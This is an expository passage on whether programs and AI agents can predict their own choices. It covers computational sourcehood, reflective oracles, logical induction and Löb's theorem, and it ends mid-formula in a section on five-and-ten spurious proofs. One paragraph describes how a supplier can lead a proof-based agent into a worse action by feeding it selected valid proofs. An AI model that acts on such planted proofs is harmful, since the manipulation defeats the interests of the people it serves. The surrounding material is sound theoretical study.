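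If the computer predicted the omelette by some unrelated method, John might worry that his thoughts had nothing to do with his choice. But if it could succeed only by reproducing those thoughts, he could say they were the source of the choice, both in the safe and in the kitchen. Krumm and Müller call this computational sourcehood. They conjecture that a universal machine usually has to run some form of step-by-step simulation of another program to reproduce its outputs. This would apply even to very slow predictions, whereas computational irreducibility is mainly about speed.

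They haven't been able to prove the conjecture, or even state it precisely. The universal machines in textbooks simulate programs step by step, but it is easy to build one that sometimes doesn't. Suppose a program calculates a huge prime number and then halts without any output. A universal machine could have a special instruction to recognise this program and halt immediately. So the conjecture can only be true of "most" programs, and it isn't clear what "most" should mean.

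It is also difficult to define when a machine contains a simulation. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that works step by step but encrypts nearly everything it simulates, so no simple method could read the simulated program's state from its memory. But if more powerful reading methods are allowed, even a machine that only counts 1, 2, 3 and so on would contain a simulation of every program, because the reading method could use the count as the number of steps to run and do the simulation itself. Their final definition requires similar states of the simulated program to correspond to similar states of the machine, but they have no exact definition of "similar".

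The conjecture is about reproducing a program's exact output for every input. Rougher predictions can take much less computation. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) describes a small program he wrote to guess which of two keys a person would press next. It checked which key had usually followed the latest few presses, and was regularly right about 70 per cent of the time. A neighbour who noticed that John always makes the omelette on his wife's birthday could predict even more accurately whether he will make it that day, without simulating his brain.

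Aaronson reaches a conclusion similar to Krumm and Müller's about perfect prediction. A person can base a choice on anything, such as whether the name of a childhood friend has an even number of letters. A predictor that is always right would therefore need to know everything about the person that could affect the choice. Aaronson sees no way to tell such a predictor apart from a second copy of the person.

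### Faster machines, copies and sealed envelopes

Lloyd's theorem is stated in steps, and a faster machine can take more steps in less time. Suppose an agent runs at a million steps per second and needs a full second to decide. Another machine runs at 50 million steps per second and takes ten steps to simulate each of the agent's. If both start together, the simulation finishes in 0.2 seconds, 0.8 seconds before the agent decides. There is no regress, because the faster machine doesn't have to simulate its own work. Even if the agent's code is irreducible, a fast enough machine can get through all the steps first.

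A predictor can also be an identical copy that starts earlier. If a programmer gives a copy of the agent the same memory and input at 8 a.m. and starts the original at 9 a.m., the copy will reach the decision an hour before the original. But the programmer has to know at 8 a.m. what input the original will receive. If the decision depends on a sensor reading taken at 9 a.m., the copy can't use it any sooner than the original can. If the agent checks a clock, the programmer also has to set the copy's clock to 9 a.m., or the copy may do something else.

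If the programmer tells the original what the copy did, the copy's action becomes a revealed prediction. The original then has an input that the copy didn't have, so it may act differently.

Aaronson argues that limits on self-prediction can't stop one agent, Alice, from predicting another, Bob, and that she needs only slightly more computing power than he has to do it. For example, there is a program that takes about n^2.0001 steps and can simulate any program that takes n² steps. But as in Lewis and Richardson's objection to Scriven, Alice and Bob can't both predict each other by full simulation.

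If Bob likes to defy predictions, Alice has to keep hers from him until he has acted. So that she can still prove afterwards that she knew what he would do, Aaronson suggests that she put her prediction in a sealed envelope for Bob to open later, or send him a cryptographic commitment, which is the digital equivalent. She can make one by combining the prediction with a long random number, applying a standard one-way function, and sending Bob the result. He can't work out the prediction from it, and she can't later find a different prediction that gives the same result. After Bob has acted, Alice tells him the prediction and the random number, and he checks that they produce the result she sent. Unlike Lloyd's theorem, this method's security depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard to solve.

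According to Aaronson, if Alice could reliably predict Bob's actions, Bob's view of himself would probably change as much as if he had known the predictions in advance. He therefore thinks the main question about limits on predicting people is whether Alice can get enough information about Bob, not how long the computation takes. Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state, and Aaronson considers it an open question whether this prevents people from copying a brain accurately enough to predict it.

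Anyone with access to a program on an ordinary digital computer can copy its code and memory exactly. An AI's developers could therefore run a copy of it on a faster computer with the same input and learn its choice in advance, even though the AI itself may be unable to predict that choice.

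## What a program can correctly predict about itself

In 2010, members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued over whether an AI has to run its code to find out what it will decide. They were commenting on a post called *two straw men fighting*, which claimed that people still have to go through the whole process of deciding, even if physics determines what they decide. One commenter asked about an AI that knew its own source code. A sceptic replied that no AI can predict its decisions in detail before making them, and that having the code doesn't help.

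Another participant answered with a robot whose main decision function works like this:

```
def decide(surroundings):
    if under_water(surroundings):
        return "self-destruct"
    return think_it_over(surroundings)
```

The robot can prove that it will self-destruct if it falls into the water, however long and obscure the function `think_it_over` is, because under water the program never reaches that function. The proof assumes only that the robot doesn't rewrite its code and that its water sensor works.

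A second example program analyses its own code, counts through two nested loops, and then betrays its partner in a game if the outer counter has passed 2. On a machine with 32-bit numbers, the loops take about 18 billion billion steps, or nearly 600 years at a billion steps per second. But, like the decider that counts to a million, the program can quickly work out from its code that it will betray its partner. It also has to prove that its self-analysis finishes and doesn't change anything else, which is easy if the analysis has a step limit.

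The sceptic objected that self-destruction under water isn't an intelligent decision, and that predicting it is like predicting that you will die if something crushes your brain. The other side replied that the objection just redefines "decision" to exclude anything predictable. They also pointed out that an AI can study one module at a time. If it finds that it factors numbers by trying every possible divisor, it can switch to a faster method without knowing which factors either method will find.

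The robot and loop examples show that an AI does not always have to run its code to learn what it will do, and the sceptic conceded that an AI can predict some aspects of its behaviour. The sceptic still held that the code for intelligent decisions is never transparent to the AI that uses it, but had no proof and said that none was possible without a mathematical definition of intelligence. There is a practical reason to expect something similar, though. When an AI finds a faster way to get the result of a slow piece of code, it can replace the code, as with factoring. After enough of these replacements, the only slow code left is code for which it has found no shortcut.

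### Proofs about one's own code

The robot's proof covers a single branch of its program, so the robot cannot use the proof to predict what it will do on dry land or whether it will ever fall into the water.

Other proofs cover every possible input. Suppose a program controls a pump that gives a patient a drug:

```
def dose(patient):
    return min(calculate(patient), 10)
```

The last step lowers any result above 10 units to 10, so the program can prove that it will never give more than 10 units at once, even if it can't predict anything else about `calculate`. If the calculation runs forever, the pump gives nothing, which is also within the limit. To prove that it will always return a dose, the program would need a timer that stops the calculation and returns a default dose.

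Rice's theorem rules out a general method for telling which programs respect a given limit on their behaviour. But a programmer can still write a particular program so that it's easy to prove that it respects the limit. A designer who wants an AI to predict some feature of its own behaviour can put a simple check between its complicated reasoning and its actions.

Simple rules can also serve as binding commitments. One LessWrong participant suggested that an agent could gain an advantage in negotiations by showing its source code and proving that it will keep a promise. Suppose a buyer's code sends the payment as soon as the goods arrive. The seller can read this rule and ship the goods without worrying that the buyer will change its mind. The seller also has to be sure that the buyer is running the code it showed.

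If the buyer can rewrite its own code, the proof must also show that no future version will drop the payment rule, even though the buyer doesn't yet know what those versions will look like or what else they will do.

### Expecting to win without knowing the moves

An agent that replaces itself with a better version usually has to approve the new design without knowing exactly what it will do. *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains this with chess. Anyone who could predict a superhuman chess program's moves unaided could play superhuman chess by making the same moves. The programmer who writes such a program therefore can't predict its moves without a computer's help. But as the program gets stronger, the programmer becomes more confident that it will win.

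The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, its programmers could conclude from the way it searched through possible continuations that its moves would be aimed at winning.

Many different games can end in the same win, so the result is much easier to predict than the moves. Suppose a program is 99 per cent sure of beating a beginner but has three equally likely candidates for each of its next 40 moves. Its chance of guessing all 40 correctly is one in 3^40, or about one in 12 billion billion.

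A program is exactly as strong as itself, so the argument about playing strength doesn't apply directly to self-prediction, but a similar argument about time does. If a chess program could predict in one second which move it would choose after thinking for a minute, it could play that move at once and save the other 59 seconds. So when the full minute is worth spending, the program can't yet know which move it will choose, but it can still know the goal of its thinking. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* points out that a chess player that models itself wouldn't spend another minute thinking if it expected its thoughts to aim at losing.

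This kind of prediction depends on the agent being good enough to reach its goal. Against an equally strong opponent, the chess program can predict that it will try to win, but not that it will succeed. The chess programmer's informal confidence is also hard to turn into a proof. Demski and Garrabrant's list of open problems in their field includes how an agent can justifiably trust a much more capable successor.

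### Forecasts in probabilities

A forecast can also give a probability instead of naming an action, which sometimes makes a correct forecast possible even for an agent that reacts against it. Let p be the forecast probability that an agent will act, and f(p) the actual probability after it learns p. The forecast is correct if p = f(p).

The table compares two agents that react against their forecasts. The gradual agent acts with probability 1 − p, and the abrupt agent acts exactly when p is below one half.

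| Forecast p | Gradual agent's chance of acting | Abrupt agent's chance of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the gradual agent, a forecast of ½ is correct because p = ½ solves p = 1 − p. The abrupt agent has no correct forecast. Its chance of acting is always 0 or 1, so any forecast between them is wrong. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are also wrong, because the agent acts when the forecast is 0 and doesn't act when it is 1.

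The abrupt agent has no fixed point because its f jumps from 1 to 0. If f has no jumps, it always has a fixed point. At p = 0, f(p) is at least p, and at p = 1 it is at most p, so without a jump the two must be equal somewhere from p = 0 to p = 1.

A deterministic program can't be a gradual agent. With its memory and other inputs fixed, it either acts or doesn't when given a forecast p, so f(p) is always 0 or 1. If the forecast affects what the program does, f must jump between 0 and 1.

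A deterministic program can imitate the gradual agent with a pseudorandom number generator, which calculates numbers that look random. Suppose it generates a number u between 0 and 1 and acts if u is less than 1 − p. For anyone who can't calculate u, 50 per cent is a good forecast. But an AI that has the generator's code and memory can calculate u. If u is 0.3, the AI can see that it will act exactly when p is below 0.7. This makes it an abrupt agent with a different threshold, so there is no longer a fixed point.

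### Oracles that answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how to give even abrupt agents a correct forecast. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions, including ones that no program could answer by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. It takes a program M and a probability p, and returns 1 if M's chance of outputting 1 is above p, or 0 if it is below p. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

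The abrupt agent can now ask the oracle whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, and then output the opposite of the answer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as doing "whichever the oracle says is less likely". If the chance were above one half, the oracle would return 1 and the agent would certainly output 0, which is a contradiction. A chance below one half is also contradictory, because the oracle would return 0 and the agent would certainly output 1. The chance must therefore be exactly one half, with the oracle returning 1 half the time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that every reflective oracle must treat this question the same way.

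At the threshold, where f jumps, the oracle can return 1 with any probability. The agent's chance of acting can therefore take any value between 0 and 1, including the one that makes the forecast correct.

This only works if programs can't find out the oracle's exact odds. Suppose a program asks the same question 1,001 times and does the opposite of the majority answer. The majority can go either way by chance, so the program's probability of outputting 1 changes smoothly with the odds, and odds of one half remain consistent. But if a program could calculate the odds to within a third with no chance of error, it could react to them with certainty, and the contradiction would return. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses this argument to prove that a reflective oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem, because its random answers provide too little information.

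Fallenstein and colleagues apply their oracles to the game Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. If each could predict the other's choice, whichever was about to lose would switch, so no pair of choices is consistent with both predictions. With a reflective oracle, each player chooses heads half the time and can know that the other does the same. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this type always play a Nash equilibrium.

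The guard robot from earlier, which earns 10 points for guarding the north gate, 7 for the south and 5 more for surprising the burglars, can also reach an equilibrium if the burglars only want to guess correctly. In equilibrium, the robot goes north half the time and the burglars expect it there 80 per cent of the time. The robot then averages 11 points at either gate, and the burglars are right half the time whatever they guess. The robot could publish the forecast "north, 50 per cent" without making it false or helping the burglars.

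Reflective oracles also solve a problem for an idealised predictor that learns from experience. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by combining all the computable hypotheses about it, with more weight on those that have shorter descriptions. These forecasts are harder to compute than the hypotheses themselves, so the programs being predicted can't in general calculate them and respond. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that giving the predictor and the programs an ordinary deterministic oracle doesn't help, because the best predictor of programs with that oracle needs a stronger one. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is itself one of the programs it predicts.

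Such a predictor can learn about programs that use its own forecasts. If a program's shortest description is 20 bits long, the predictor gives the program's actual outputs at least 1/2^20, or about a millionth, of the probability that a perfect model of the program would give them. This bound applies to the whole sequence of outputs, however long, so over a million outputs the predictor's average disadvantage is at most 20 millionths of a bit per output.

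No program can calculate a reflective oracle exactly. According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, one such oracle is limit computable, meaning a program can produce better and better approximations to it, but with no way to tell how close they are. The oracle also makes the abrupt agent's behaviour random, so the result doesn't give a deterministic program a way to predict itself.

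### Betting on the output of a known program

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a deterministic forecaster that an ordinary computer could run, though far too slowly to be useful. It assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical statements, including statements about what a known program will output.

Standard probability theory can't do this because it doesn't allow logical uncertainty. For example, few people know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, that fact follows from any true statement, such as 1 + 1 = 2. The rules of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

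Garrabrant and colleagues treat a forecaster's probabilities as prices. Each statement has a share worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. Every day, a slow theorem prover proves more statements, and traders buy and sell shares at the forecaster's prices. The forecaster is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

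Each day, the algorithm combines more of these traders, gives each a budget, and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. The traders' orders must change smoothly with the prices, so no trader can jump from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. This smoothness guarantees that suitable prices exist, as it does with the gradual agent.

Suppose an AI uses a logical inductor to predict what its own code will do. Let statement n be that some slow part of the code outputs 0 on input n. If all these statements are provable, the inductor's probability for statement n on day n approaches 1, even if the proof of that statement won't arrive for centuries. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying shares in these statements for less than a dollar and collecting a dollar for each one when its proof arrived. If the outputs are as hard to predict as the digits of π, the inductor's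 probabilities approach the right frequencies, such as 10 per cent for a 7. For programs that never halt, the inductor gives a probability approaching 0 to their halting within any computable time limit, even if nobody can prove that they run forever.

The inductor also learns to tell whether its own current probability for a statement is above 70 per cent, unless that probability falls within a margin around 70 per cent that shrinks over time.

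An agent can try to defy the inductor's forecasts of its actions. On day n, it runs the inductor to get the probability that it will output 1 that day, and outputs 1 exactly when that probability is below one half. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's forecasts for such statements converge to one half. The argument treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the agent outputs 1. If the price kept dropping to 45 cents, traders could buy shares and make 55 cents on each, because the agent would output 1. If it kept rising to 55 cents, they could profit by selling shares, because the agent would output 0 and the shares would pay nothing.

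Both the forecast and the output are deterministic. Each day, the agent outputs 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. The forecast doesn't identify the output, but it is a reasonable probability to assign because it stays so close to one half that it is hard to tell in advance which side it will be on. Another theorem in the paper implies that the share of days on which the agent outputs 1 keeps returning arbitrarily close to one half.

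*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a human example. A friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. If you become confident that the claim is true or that it is false, your confidence makes you wrong. The best you can do is stay so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability above or below it.

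*Logical Induction* also proves that a logical inductor trusts its later forecasts. Roughly, if it learns that it will later consider a statement more than 90 per cent likely, it already considers the statement at least 90 per cent likely. If the inductor had exact information about its later forecasts, this would fail for a statement that is true exactly if its later probability is below 90 per cent, because learning that the later probability will be above 90 per cent would show that the statement is false. The theorem avoids this case by giving the inductor slightly imprecise information.

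All these guarantees apply only in the long run. Someone could replace every probability on day 23 with zero, and the forecaster would still count as a logical inductor, because a single bad day can't give a trader unlimited profits. So the definition doesn't guarantee a good forecast on any particular day, including the day an AI has to decide.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every provable statement and any chosen level below 1, a day after which the statement's probability would stay above that level. Someone could then test any statement by searching for a proof of it and, at the same time, for a day on which its probability is too low for a provable statement. One of the searches would always succeed, because the probability of an unprovable statement settles at a value below 1. The test would therefore determine which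 statements are provable and so, for a sound theory of arithmetic, which programs halt, which no general method can do.

### A machine that knows its own code

*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) studies idealised machines that know everything that follows from their axioms, however long the proof, and nothing else. A machine is factive if everything it knows is true. The logician William Reinhardt had already shown that a machine can't know both its own exact code and that it is factive.

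Suppose a machine knows its own code and also knows that everything it knows is true. These two pieces of knowledge conflict. Let D be a program that goes through everything the machine knows, and halts if it finds the statement "D runs forever". From its own code, the machine can work out that if it ever knows this statement, D will find the statement and halt, which makes the statement false. Since the machine knows that everything it knows is true, it can conclude that it will never know the statement. D will therefore never find the statement, so D runs forever. But the machine has now proved that D runs forever, so it knows the statement. D then finds the statement and halts, so the machine knows something false.

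Alexander's machine knows its own code but doesn't know that everything it knows is true. It can therefore prove that if everything it knows is true, then D runs forever, but it can't conclude that D runs forever.

To construct the machine, Alexander starts with a separate list of axioms for each number n. Each list contains the axioms of arithmetic, some rules about knowledge, and the claim that the machine's knowledge is exactly what program number n prints. For most n this claim is false, because program n prints something other than the consequences of list n. But a computer can use n to find a program that does print those consequences, so by Kleene's recursion theorem there is some n for which program n prints exactly the consequences of list n. A machine with that list is right about its own code. It is also factive, meaning that everything it knows is true, although it doesn't know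 that it is factive.

Timothy Carlson proved that a machine can know both that it is factive, meaning that everything it knows is true, and that it has some code, as long as it doesn't know which code.

Suppose Alexander's machine checks other programs and prints "safe" whenever it proves that one never crashes. It can prove from its own code that it will print "safe" only after finding such a proof. But if it can't prove that a particular program never crashes, it also can't prove that printing "safe" for that program would mean the program never crashes.

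## What goes wrong when an agent proves its own choice in advance

Löb's theorem limits what Alexander's machine can prove about its own "safe" verdicts, and it causes more serious trouble for an agent that chooses its actions by searching for proofs. Such an agent can prove in advance that it will take the worse of two options, and then take it because of the proof.

### An agent that chooses by proof

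A LessWrong post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), describes a proof-based agent. The world is a deterministic program, `world()`, which calls another deterministic program, `agent()`. `agent()` returns an action, and `world()` returns a payoff. The agent has the source code of both. It searches, up to a length limit, for proofs of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns A, then `world()` returns U", then returns the action with the highest U it found.

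The post applies this to Newcomb's problem. A perfect predictor puts $1,000 in one box. It puts $1 million in a second box, but only if it predicts that the agent will take the second box alone. The program can represent the prediction by calling the agent an extra time:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if agent() == "one box" else 0
    return box2 if agent() == "one box" else box1 + box2
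```

The agent can prove from the code of `world()` that "one box" leads to 1,000,000 and "both boxes" leads to 1,000, so it takes one box. It doesn't need to know which call is the prediction and which is the real choice.

The agent takes only one action, so it compares that action with others it won't take. Its statement about the chosen action is reliable because choosing the action makes the first half of the statement true, but its statements about the other actions can be unreliable.

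### An "if" with a false first half

In mathematical logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. This convention lets "if a number is divisible by 4, then it is even" hold for every number, without 5 counting as a counterexample.

The convention works badly for comparing actions. A commenter on the 2010 post gives the example of a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Suppose the agent believes these two statements:

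- If I take action 1, I get 1.
- If I take action 2, I get 5.

It therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. The second statement is true because that is what happened. The first is true because the agent didn't take action 1, so there is no counterexample. The agent lost 995 without believing anything false.

### The five-and-ten problem

Requiring proofs doesn't prevent this. In an example that Demski and Garrabrant use, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. In outline, the two programs are:

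```
def world():
    return 10 if agent() == 10 else 5

def agent():
    # Search for a proof that taking 5 pays x
    # and taking 10 pays y, where x > y.
    return 5 if proof_found else 10
```

The agent considers payoffs of 0, 5 and 10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds a proof that leads it to take $5, even though it seems that the larger payoff of the $10 bill would rule out such a proof and the agent would take $10 by default.

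It finds a proof of the following statement, S: "If the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0." The table shows when each half of S is true.

| What the agent does | "If it takes 5, it gets 5" | "If it takes 10, it gets 0" |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 5 and gets 5 | true | true |
| Takes 10 and gets 10 | true | false |

So S is true exactly when the agent takes $5, and the agent takes $5 if it finds a proof of S. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 connects these two facts.

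Löb's theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs and proofs. By the theorem, if such a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. People who trust the system believe that "if P is provable, then P is true" holds for every statement P, but the system can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway.

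The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as a program can use its own text. L is the sentence "If L is provable, then S." Assume that the system can prove "if S is provable, then S".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove "if L is provable, then S", because that is L.
2. The system can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
3. From these two results, the system can prove S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
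4. By the assumption, it follows that if L is provable, then S.
5. But that is L, so the system has now proved L. Since L is provable, S follows.

*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* sets a puzzle in which misusing the theorem leads to the conclusion that every unprovable statement is true, including 2 = 1. The theorem requires the system to prove "if S is provable, then S", and it isn't enough for this to be true. "If 2 = 1 is provable, then 2 = 1" is true of a consistent system, because 2 = 1 isn't provable. But the system can't prove this, because doing so would prove its own consistency.

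For the agent with the two bills, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes $5.
2. The world then returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't take $10, so the second half is true for lack of a counterexample.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out.
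5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Because the agent's search has a length limit, steps 4 and 5 need a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Logicians have proved one, and it applies if the limit is high enough.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid and its conclusion is true, so the agent can't correct its choice by thinking longer.

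They take the example to show that nobody has a good formal account of what "would happen" if an agent did something it won't do, not to predict that intelligent machines will leave $10 bills on tables. People manage without such an account. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might think that they would have to be blind to take the $5. That odd thought is harmless because it makes the worse option look bad, whereas the formal agent reaches an odd conclusion that makes the better option look bad.

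The umbrella agent can prove its own action without any such trouble, because it never asks what would happen if it did something else.

### The order of the search

The agent in the example takes $5 if it finds a suitable proof and $10 otherwise, which might seem biased against the $10 bill. A less biased agent could look for any proof about what both actions pay, shortest first, and then take the better action. With these two bills it takes $10, because the proof that each action pays the value of its bill is very short.

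But this depends on the $10 payoff being easy to calculate. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) considers a world that runs a long calculation before paying out the larger amount. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal for agents whose environment may contain predictions of them.) A proof that the agent would receive the larger amount has to work through that calculation. The spurious proof stays about as short as before, because it doesn't depend on what the world does after an action the agent never takes. An agent that tries short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice for the wrong reason.

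The 2012 post also describes how someone can lead an agent to a bad choice by selecting which valid proofs to give it. The agent checks each proof and acts on any valid one showing that some action is best. Suppose one action yields 5 and the other yields 10. The supplier writes a program that looks for a proof that the first action yields 5 and that anything else yields at most 5. Such a proof exists by Löb's theorem, so the agent checks it, finds no error and takes the worse action.

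In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out how the search order determines the agent's choice. His agent has a halting oracle that tells it whether a statement has a proof of any length. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one that provably follows from the action.

For each action, the agent stores either the true payoff or the first payoff on that action's list. To see why, suppose it can prove a wrong payoff for some action. It can also prove the true one, and an action can't have two payoffs, so it can prove that it won't take the action. It can then prove, for any payoff on the list, that taking the action yields that payoff, so it stores the first one it tries.

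Suppose the list for the $10 bill starts with 0. If the agent could prove that it won't take the $10 bill, it would store 0 for that bill and take the $5 bill. A proof that it won't take the $10 bill would therefore guarantee that it won't, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. If the list started with 10 instead, the argument would fail, because the proof wouldn't lower the value stored for the $10 bill.

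### Playing chicken

Vladimir Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, presents a repair that he credits partly to Vladimir Nesov. The agent follows three steps:

1. If there is a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once.
2. Otherwise, it finds a payoff that provably follows from each action. If some action has none, it gives up.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

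Nesov described the first step as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". This step is called playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

The first step never runs if the proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements. Suppose the system proved that the agent won't take $5. The agent would find the proof and take $5, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore can't prove that the agent won't take a particular action.

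The agent's proof system can't prove what the agent will do either. A proof that the agent will take $10 would also show that it won't take $5, and the agent would respond by taking $5. In effect, the agent is a contrary device that reacts to proofs about itself. Its ignorance comes from its design, so more computing power doesn't remove it, and neither does a halting oracle.

The agent's ignorance of its own choice prevents spurious proofs. If the agent could prove two different payoffs for the same action, it could prove that it won't take that action, and a sound system can't prove this. So the agent can prove only the correct payoff for each action. It proves that taking the $5 bill yields $5 and taking the $10 bill yields $10, so it takes the $10 bill.

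The reader can conclude that the agent will take $10, but the agent's own system can't prove it. The reader's argument assumes that the system is sound, which the system can't prove about itself. A separate part of the agent could make the same assumption and store the correct prediction. This does no harm if the deciding part never uses the prediction, as with the umbrella agent's hidden forecast.

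An agent can also play chicken without a special rule. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the payoff it is considering. If this agent could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best possible payoff, so it would take either that action or another that provably leads to the best payoff. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for his agents, trying the best payoff first for every action is the only order that guarantees the best result in every world.

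This version can sometimes prove its choice in advance. Suppose the best possible payoff is 10, and the agent first checks whether taking the $10 bill provably leads to that payoff. It does, so the agent takes the bill without checking further, and its own proof system can prove that it will. The proof is harmless because no spurious claim about the other bill could assign it a payoff above 10.

If the agent checks the $5 bill first, it starts by looking for a proof that taking $5 leads to 10. No such proof exists, but the system can't prove that, so it can't prove that the agent will go on to the $10 bill. The agent takes $10 whichever bill it checks first, but it can prove this in advance only if it starts with the $10 bill.

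### Objections to the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen doesn't find the rule fully satisfying, since the agent seems to be sabotaging its knowledge of itself. He also points out that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. The obvious version, which has the agent immediately take any action whose probability is zero, may only raise that probability to something infinitely small.

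The first step also affects what agents can prove about each other, even though it never runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Two identical chicken-playing agents can prove that they will act alike, so they cooperate. But if their first steps check the actions in different orders, they can't prove this without ruling out that the step ever runs, which would require assuming that their proof system is sound. They therefore fail to cooperate.

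The method also fails at analysing other programs. Soares and Fallenstein apply their best-first procedure to a program that always returns "Low", in a world where returning "High" gets 3, "Med" gets 2 and "Low" gets 1. One can prove that the program doesn't return "Med", and therefore also that if it returns "Med", it gets 3. The procedure may therefore pick "Med" as the program's best option. In an earlier paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), they ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

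Another objection is that a spurious proof might rely on a side effect of the choice. Suppose an agent always pictures the number on a bill, and no other number, just before taking it. It might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving which bill it will take. It might also prove that if it takes $10, it will picture 10 and not 5. Taking $10 then implies a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. Yet the agent doesn't seem to have proved anything that would trigger the chicken rule.

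In fact it has, because anything that implies a contradiction is false. Together, the two results prove that the agent won't take $10, and an agent with a halting oracle would find this proof and take $10. So a sound agent of this kind also can't prove in advance which number it will picture, or any other side effect that would reveal its choice. The objection is more serious for a practical agent, whose first step might run out of time before combining the two results.

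The chicken rule can fail even with a halting oracle if the payoff depends on what is provable. Suppose the left door always pays 2. The right door pays 1 if the agent provably won't choose it, and 3 otherwise. A sound system has no such proof, so the right door would pay 3, but the agent chooses the left one.

Let R be the statement "if the agent goes right, it gets 1", and suppose R is provable. The agent could then go right for only two reasons. Either the first step found a proof that it won't go right, or the third step preferred the right door, which requires a proof that the right door pays 3. Combined with R, that second proof would prove that the agent won't go right. In both cases it is provable that the agent won't go right, so the right door pays 1 and R is true. By Löb's theorem, R is provable, and the agent prefers 2 to 1.

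### Troll Bridge

In a related example, *Troll Bridge*, a troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it because the agent's reasoning is inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a short version in code. The agent gets 10 for crossing if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and it gets 5 for staying put. It crosses only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that crossing gets it 10.

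Peano arithmetic is consistent, so crossing would pay 10, but the agent doesn't cross. Suppose Peano arithmetic could prove that crossing pays 0. If the agent crossed anyway, it must have proved that crossing pays 10. Together, these two results would prove that the agent doesn't cross. But Peano arithmetic could also prove that the agent does cross, by checking the proof that made it cross. Peano arithmetic would then be inconsistent, so crossing would pay 0. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that crossing pays 0, so the agent doesn't cross.

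The chicken rule doesn't help, because Peano arithmetic can't prove that the agent won't cross. If it could, it would also prove that some statement has no proof, and therefore its own consistency. So the misleading "if" statement doesn't come from a proof that its first half is false.

People disagree about whether the agent is making a mistake. *Troll Bridge* compares it to someone who avoids smoking in a world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Staying off the bridge doesn't make arithmetic consistent, just as avoiding cigarettes doesn't remove the lesion. Some readers think the agent is being sensible, because the only proof that would make it cross could exist only if its reasoning were broken. But a program that simply crosses gets 10, which supports the view that the agent is mistaken. People also disagree about whether the argument applies to agents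 that use probabilities and can search only a limited number of proofs.

### Acting at random now and then

An agent that uses probabilities has its own version of the five-and-ten problem. The probability of getting $10 given that it takes the $10 bill is

P(gets 10 and takes 10) / P(takes 10)

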